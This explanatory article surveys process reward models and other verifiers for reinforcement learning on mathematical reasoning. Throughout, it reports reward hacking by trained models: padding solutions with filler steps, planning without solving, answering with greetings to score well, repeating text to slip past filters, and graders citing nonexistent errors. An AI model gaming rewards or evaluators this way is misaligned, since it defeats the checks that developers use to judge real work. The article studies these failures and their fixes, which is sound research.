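### Padding a solution to raise its score

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that an attempt collects. If those rewards are step scores, a solution can earn more simply by having more steps. Compare five good steps that score 0.9 each with ten padded steps that score 0.8:

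| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | **0.9** | **0.59** |
| Ten steps at 0.8 | **8.0** | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Of the three rules, only summing the step scores ranks the padded solution higher. Developers usually rank finished answers by the minimum or the product, so the same PRM can rank answers well and still reward padding if training uses the sum.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, rewarding it with 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point per step, based on the PRM's score. Six filler steps scored at 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than the reward for a correct answer.

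In one case, the problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these only 0.12 to 0.20, but even low scores added to the total, which reached 146.

The effect on MATH accuracy was severe. (An epoch is one pass through the training questions.)

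| Reward | Accuracy with the likeliest tokens | Accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus step scores with both repairs | 31.4% | 28.2% |

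Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A filler step still pays if it scores above the average.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5, so an extra step can never raise the total. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except the final step, which is rewarded only by the answer check. If the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.2, −0.25 and 0.95. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding more steps after the first would not change the total.

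With both repairs, the step scores stopped hurting performance and added about a point over answer checks alone. In tests on six models, they helped on nearly every measure, but the gains over answer checks were modest.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

The PRM in those experiments was a small model trained on automatic labels, so a better scorer might have resisted exploitation. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, which had an F1 of 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, a point above the previous best. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

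This time the model learned to plan without solving anything. The PRM gave negative scores to wrong steps and positive ones to the planning steps that came before them. Here is an invented example of a failed solution, with the reward that each step receives under the sum and under Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
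| Adds detail to the plan | +0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Makes a wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Draws a conclusion from it | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The sum rewards the opening plan and penalizes the attempt to carry it out. PURE gives the worst score in the solution to the worst step and every step before it, and gives later steps nothing. (In practice it approximates this rule by giving low scores much more weight.)

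PURE made training far more stable. Using step scores alone, the model did about as well on the five tests as with answer checks alone, which averaged 48.3%. (The paper gives an average of 49.3% for step scores alone, but the scores it lists average 48.3%.) The model trained on step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

At step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had started to respond with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A standard process reward model (PRM) scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a harmless first line a high score even when no solution follows. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

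Scoring a response by its lowest step score removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to stop early, because every further step could lower the score. For example, a response that is only a greeting and scores 0.95 beats a complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

Adding answer checks for 800 of the 8,000 training questions largely solved this problem. Training stayed stable, and the average score rose to 53.3%, 5 points higher than with answer checks alone. Most of that lead came from the 40 questions of AMC 2023, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests, the lead averaged only 0.6 points. The mixed reward also scored higher on two other base models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, which makes the advantage more believable. All these scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

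### When the model outgrows its scorer

Better labels can make a PRM more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, as the Qwen team did by filtering automatic labels. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the text the PRM has to score. PRM800K consists of attempts to solve MATH problems, so even perfect labels on it would do little to help a PRM score unrelated text, such as a birthday greeting.

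Cheng and colleagues saw another example when they combined answer checks with double-weighted step scores. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and by step 365, training had collapsed. The answer check accepted these responses, and the PRM had never learned to penalize repetition. Adding a filter that counted repetitive responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model began to repeat itself in ways the filter missed. In a milder case, *Math-Shepherd*'s scorer lost its advantage over majority voting after reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of distribution shift as a cause of reward hacking.

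Harder questions can have a similar effect even before the model changes. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500. The scores matched much less well on OlympiadBench and on the training questions from *DAPO*, which are the kind of hard questions developers need for reinforcement learning. The PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions to the DAPO questions.

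Agrawal and colleagues also used a second PRM to check whether a model had learned to exploit the first. They trained one model on the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores. Its responses averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on *Math-Shepherd*'s. A model trained with their own method averaged 0.20 on the Qwen PRM and 0.14 on *Math-Shepherd*'s. These scores are good evidence that the first model had learned the Qwen PRM's peculiarities, but weaker evidence for their claim that the second model reasoned better, since both models answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly.

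One remedy is to retrain the process reward model (PRM) as the language model changes, but new step labels are expensive. PRIME updates its reward model using only checks of final answers, so DeepSeek's objection to retraining applies less to similar methods. Even a PRM that is never retrained can take a lot of computation to run. For their smaller model, Agrawal and colleagues used a PRM with almost five times as many parameters as the model it scored.

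### Steps outside mathematics

Defining a step can be difficult even in mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues start a new step at every blank line, so the model being trained determines how many steps its response has. When Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that penalized responses with more steps, the model learned to put everything into one step. The PRM then had only one score to give, so it no longer provided step-by-step feedback.

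Mathematical solutions tend to advance by separate calculations, but it is less clear what counts as a step in an essay, or in a program where an early design choice causes an error much later. There is also little evidence that a PRM trained on mathematics would be useful for essays or programs. Gao and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues tested only mathematics. Chi and Wang found that training PRMs on logic problems only slightly improved their ability to find errors in mathematics, so the skill may not transfer easily even between two formal subjects.

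Developers could instead train a separate process reward model for each field. This is most practical in fields like coding, where a program can check the result, but outcome rewards already work there. Step scores would be more valuable in fields without such a check, but the training labels would have to come from experts or another model.

### Mistakes that the model later corrects

Scoring a solution by its worst step assumes that one mistake spoils the whole solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) relies on this assumption for ordinary step-by-step solutions, but acknowledges that it fails when a later step can correct an earlier one. Suppose a model writes 23 − 20 = 13 in the apple question, notices the slip and reaches the right answer. Another solution contains a doubtful step that it never fixes, and ends in a wrong answer:

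| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected slip, right answer | 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Uncorrected mistake, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | **0.4** | **0.14** |

Both rules choose the wrong answer. In training, PURE would also give no credit for the correction, since it comes after the worst step.

Corrections also cause errors in automatic labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find continuations that reach the right answer by explicitly revising an earlier step, and stops counting them as evidence that the step was correct. This reduces labeling errors but doesn't settle how to score a whole solution that contains a corrected mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests, only as a concept, treating a solution as a network of results that later steps can change or delete, so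 that a scorer could judge what remains.

The problem may be less common than the amount of self-reflection in long traces suggests. *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models' self-reflection removed very few of the errors in their traces. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reasoning after it. Training on traces with more reflection made the first answer more accurate but did not make the model better at correcting a wrong one. If successful corrections are this rare, a rule that ignores them will misjudge few solutions, but it would also discourage a model from learning to correct its errors.

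### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong and answer checks therefore provide no signal. The PRM's step scores then determine the update. The PRM stays off when every answer is right, and the method is ordinary GRPO when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

Groups of sampled answers often contain no correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned no reward on 41.7% of the MATH questions and 79.2% of the DAPO questions. After one epoch of GRPO, it still earned none on 39.3% and 77.5%.

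For such groups, the method adds up the scores from each step to the end of the rollout, then normalizes these totals across the group. Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on MATH and tested them on six sets of problems. Their published scores give these averages:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% | not reported |
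| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% | not reported |
| *VeriGate*'s step scores, always | 21.7% | not reported |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The paper's reported improvements of about 20% and 12% over GRPO are averages of relative gains. On AIME 2024, for example, the larger model went from two correct answers out of 30 to three, which counts as a 50% improvement. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC problems.

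Restricting when the PRM is used seems to matter more than how its scores are combined. When the step scores were multiplied together, the restriction raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%, close to the full method's result.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that normalization gives further protection. They prove that a model gains nothing from a trick that shifts or rescales all the totals in a group equally, but their proof doesn't cover padding in a single rollout. If the five-step and ten-step solutions from the start of this section both end in a wrong answer, their first steps have totals of 4.5 and 8.0. These become advantages of about +0.31 and +1.92, so training reinforces the padded solution more strongly. The answer check outweighs this incentive as soon as one rollout succeeds, but the incentive to pad remains on questions that the model never solves.

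Step scores also did little to produce those first successes. In another experiment, the smaller model trained only on 2,969 MATH questions that, after an epoch of GRPO, it had failed in every attempt. With step scores, it averaged 24.7% on the six tests, compared with 14.9% when it continued with GRPO on the same questions. Yet its share of correct answers on the hard questions stayed close to zero. The PRM seems to have taught the model something useful only for easier problems.

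Another restriction on process rewards is useful when the main worry is a persuasive but wrong solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, which makes the process reward for code depend on the result of running it. A model then can't earn reward for reasoning that looks good if its program fails, but the method doesn't help when every program fails.

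### Where a separate scorer is still useful

The case for a separate PRM is strongest when it scores a model's text but isn't used to train the model. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which failed as the only reward in training, worked well for choosing among 1,024 answers from another 7-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy on MATH to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer, and accuracy on GSM8K from 89.7% to 91.6%. Choosing an answer doesn't change the model, so the model can't gradually learn to write text that the PRM overrates.

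A reward model can also save computation by rejecting bad first steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that mistakes in the first step had an unusually large effect on the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. When several first steps were sampled and only those that a reward model scored highly were continued, generating answers took up to 70% less computation, with no loss of accuracy.

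In reinforcement learning, a process reward model (PRM) can speed up training and provide a signal when every sampled answer is wrong, but training still requires a limit on the total reward and at least some answer checks. There are also alternatives, such as PRIME, that need no step labels. For a developer who already has reliable answer checks, gains of one to five points may not justify building and maintaining a separate PRM.

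Step rewards can also make a trace a less faithful record of the model's reasoning, because they reward the content of the trace. Accuracy scores don't show this problem. OpenAI accidentally let automated graders score the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

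## What if a correct answer does not show that the reasoning is correct?

Answer checks are harder to exploit than step scores, but they don't cover the steps before the answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The answer is right and gets the full reward, so training makes this method more likely, although it wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Answer rewards can still improve reasoning on average, as Wen and colleagues found, because bad methods usually fail more often than good ones.

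Proofs are harder to reward because there is no short answer to check against a reference. A model asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even could write 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, then conclude that the claim holds, which is also how a valid proof would end.

Models that do well on final answers often write poor proofs. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 55.8% on a set of olympiad problems with checkable answers but only 20.4% on a set of olympiad proofs. A version with 235 billion parameters scored 70.5% and 34.1%. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the models are at proofs. A team member who read the smaller model's proofs found circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, and attributed them to its training on final answers. This explanation is plausible, but reading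 the proofs can't confirm it.

### Does the model use its own reasoning?

A trace can also be useless without being wrong, if the model has settled on its answer before writing it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed a measure of this called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut a trace off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and compute the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They then compare this with the probability after the full trace, p_T:

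CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Here are three invented traces, each cut at ten evenly spaced points (the last is the full trace), with logarithms to base 2:

| Trace | Probability of the final answer | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew the answer from the start | 90% at every point | 0 |
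| The last step settles the answer | 10% at nine points, then 90% | 0.48 |
| The model finds the answer halfway, then checks it | 10% at five points, then 90% | 0.27 |

The third trace scores lower than the second, even though checking an answer is good practice. CIR is therefore most informative when it is close to zero.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. A trace that only says "apply each operation to the matrix in turn" should fail, because no one could work out the answer from it without the question.

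Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's format description.

The researchers also trained models to answer directly, to see whether the traces helped. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were about 5 points less accurate on average than the models that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So low scores seem to identify traces that contribute little to the answer.

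The decline did not occur on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The researchers suggest that outcome rewards improve traces when a model can't learn the task without them. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters and a limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning. Much larger models with long traces may behave differently.

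The first of the two remedies they tried was a cold start on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 traces were enough to raise CIR after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The larger sets of traces also raised accuracy to between 50% and 63%, from about 30% without a cold start.

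The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. CIR may also have a loophole, since a model can raise it by getting worse at answering without the trace.

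Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it is easy to follow and gives the correct answer, 1/4, so it could score well on both.

### A grader that has to justify its criticism

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and learns from another model's grading of them. The grader doesn't need a reference solution. Like critique-writing PRMs, it explains its judgment, but it gives one score to the whole proof.

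DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or missing details) or 0 (a fatal flaw). The grader then learned by GRPO to write a critique and a score, with a reward of

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. If a proof fails because of an error in its second step, the grader can report a nonexistent error in the fifth, give the proof a 0, and receive the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems in a critique are real and justify its score. It then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the grader's critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from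 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grader's scores for proofs. But the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the training reward, so some of the increase could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

The model that writes the proofs, the prover, also had to grade its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. DeepSeek gave it this reward:

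0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of self-critique

If the self-critique gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for repairing it. This encourages the prover to look for errors before it finishes.

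As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new training examples. DeepSeek automated the labeling as follows:

1. The grader writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a problem several times, and the critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score as its label.
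4. If no critique reports a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments. The process works because it repeats the critique many times. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding a flaw and the critiques are independent, eight of them have an 83% chance of finding it, and 64 will almost certainly find it. But all the critiques come from the same model, so they would all miss a flaw that the model can't detect, and the faulty proof would go into the training data labeled as correct.

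### Competition results and successors

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is a gold-medal score. It also reached gold level on China's 2024 national olympiad, solving four of six problems and earning partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts working with DeepSeek, rather than the competitions' own judges, graded these proofs.

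The results also depended on a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The scores therefore measure the performance of the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier or of self-grading.

In April 2026, *QED-Nano* applied a related approach to a model with only 4 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO. The grader was an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, which marked each proof out of 7 using a marking scheme for that problem. Gemini 3 Pro had written the schemes, which gave points for intermediate results. It also judged the final tests:

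| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning (*QED-Nano*) | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| *QED-Nano* with extra search | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |

On the first test, almost all the gain from training came from copying the stronger model. On the second test, reinforcement learning contributed nearly as much as copying did. The extra search used about 22 times as many tokens per problem.

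Qu and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to fool its graders. An experienced evaluator from the team read a sample of proofs and mostly agreed with Gemini's scores, which were occasionally a little higher than the evaluator's. On one IMO problem, the evaluator rejected a long calculation that Gemini had scored much higher. The team found no clear evidence of reward hacking, although one person reading a sample could miss subtle cases.

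*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a grader with a meta-verifier's reward, as DeepSeek did, and accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks accept it. This gave an F1 of 82.1 on a held-out set, well above GPT-5.5's. Requiring all eight to agree lets fewer flawed proofs through but also rejects more sound ones. If each check wrongly accepts a flawed proof 60% of the time, eight independent checks will all accept it only 1.7% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, the grader will reject about a third of sound proofs.

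### Checking every step with Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author writes each step in a formal notation, and a program checks that it follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the author could write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 and their sum as 2(m + n + 1). Lean would accept this sum but reject 2(m + n), and it would not accept a few examples as proof of the general claim.

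Reinforcement learning can therefore use Lean as an exact process reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof. Once a tactic fails, the method counts it and everything after it as invalid. No learned model scores the steps. Other systems, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base the reward only on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

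Formal provers can be very strong. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, but Shao and colleagues note that it needed a lot of computation.

The main drawback is that translating ordinary mathematics into Lean takes expert effort and can introduce mistakes. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem, so a mistranslation can make a correct proof worthless. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 unless the translator specifies another kind of number.

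*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label steps for a grader that reads ordinary language. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in which each sentence has a matching step in Lean. The model doesn't receive Lean's output, so its mistakes remain in the proof. Lean finds the first step that fails, and another model classifies the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the formal notation.

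The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, and ended up with 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labeled steps. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these labels and, in a separate run of the same length, on the human labels in PRM800K:

| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step judged correctly) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
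| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first error found) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean labels did better on every test except *ProcessBench*, which has short solutions similar to those in PRM800K. The first test comes from the same process as the Lean training data, so the others are better evidence. The experiment doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than people's, because one training set contained proofs and the other contained solutions to problems with final answers. The practical benefit was also small. When the grader chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

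The labels were less exact than Lean's checks of the formal steps, because a model had to decide what each failure meant for the corresponding sentence in ordinary language. Before filtering, 35.8% of the failed proofs had failed because of the notation rather than the mathematics. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples of the steps where these proofs failed and judged 77% to 93% of them sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed these proofs, but in the two largest categories they kept, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 failed steps sound.

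### What can each method miss?

| Method | What it judges | Evidence for the judgment | What training can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer | A match with the answer key | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Step-scoring PRM | Each step, given the earlier ones | A number | Padding, and other text that the PRM overrates |
| Grader with a meta-verifier | The whole proof | A written critique that others can check | Flaws that both models miss |
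| Lean | Each formal step and the whole proof | Acceptance, or an error at a specific step | A mistranslated problem |

A written critique is easier to check than a bare number, because a reader can go to the step it mentions and look for the error. But that check is only as independent as whoever makes it. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. DeepSeek's method carries this risk, because the prover started each round of training as a copy of the grader and could miss the same errors.

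Lean checks proof steps without relying on a model's judgment, but exact step checks don't remove every bad incentive. A valid step can be useless, so a prover rewarded for every valid step could still increase its reward by adding useless ones, as models trained on summed PRM scores did. The reward also has to depend on finishing the proof.
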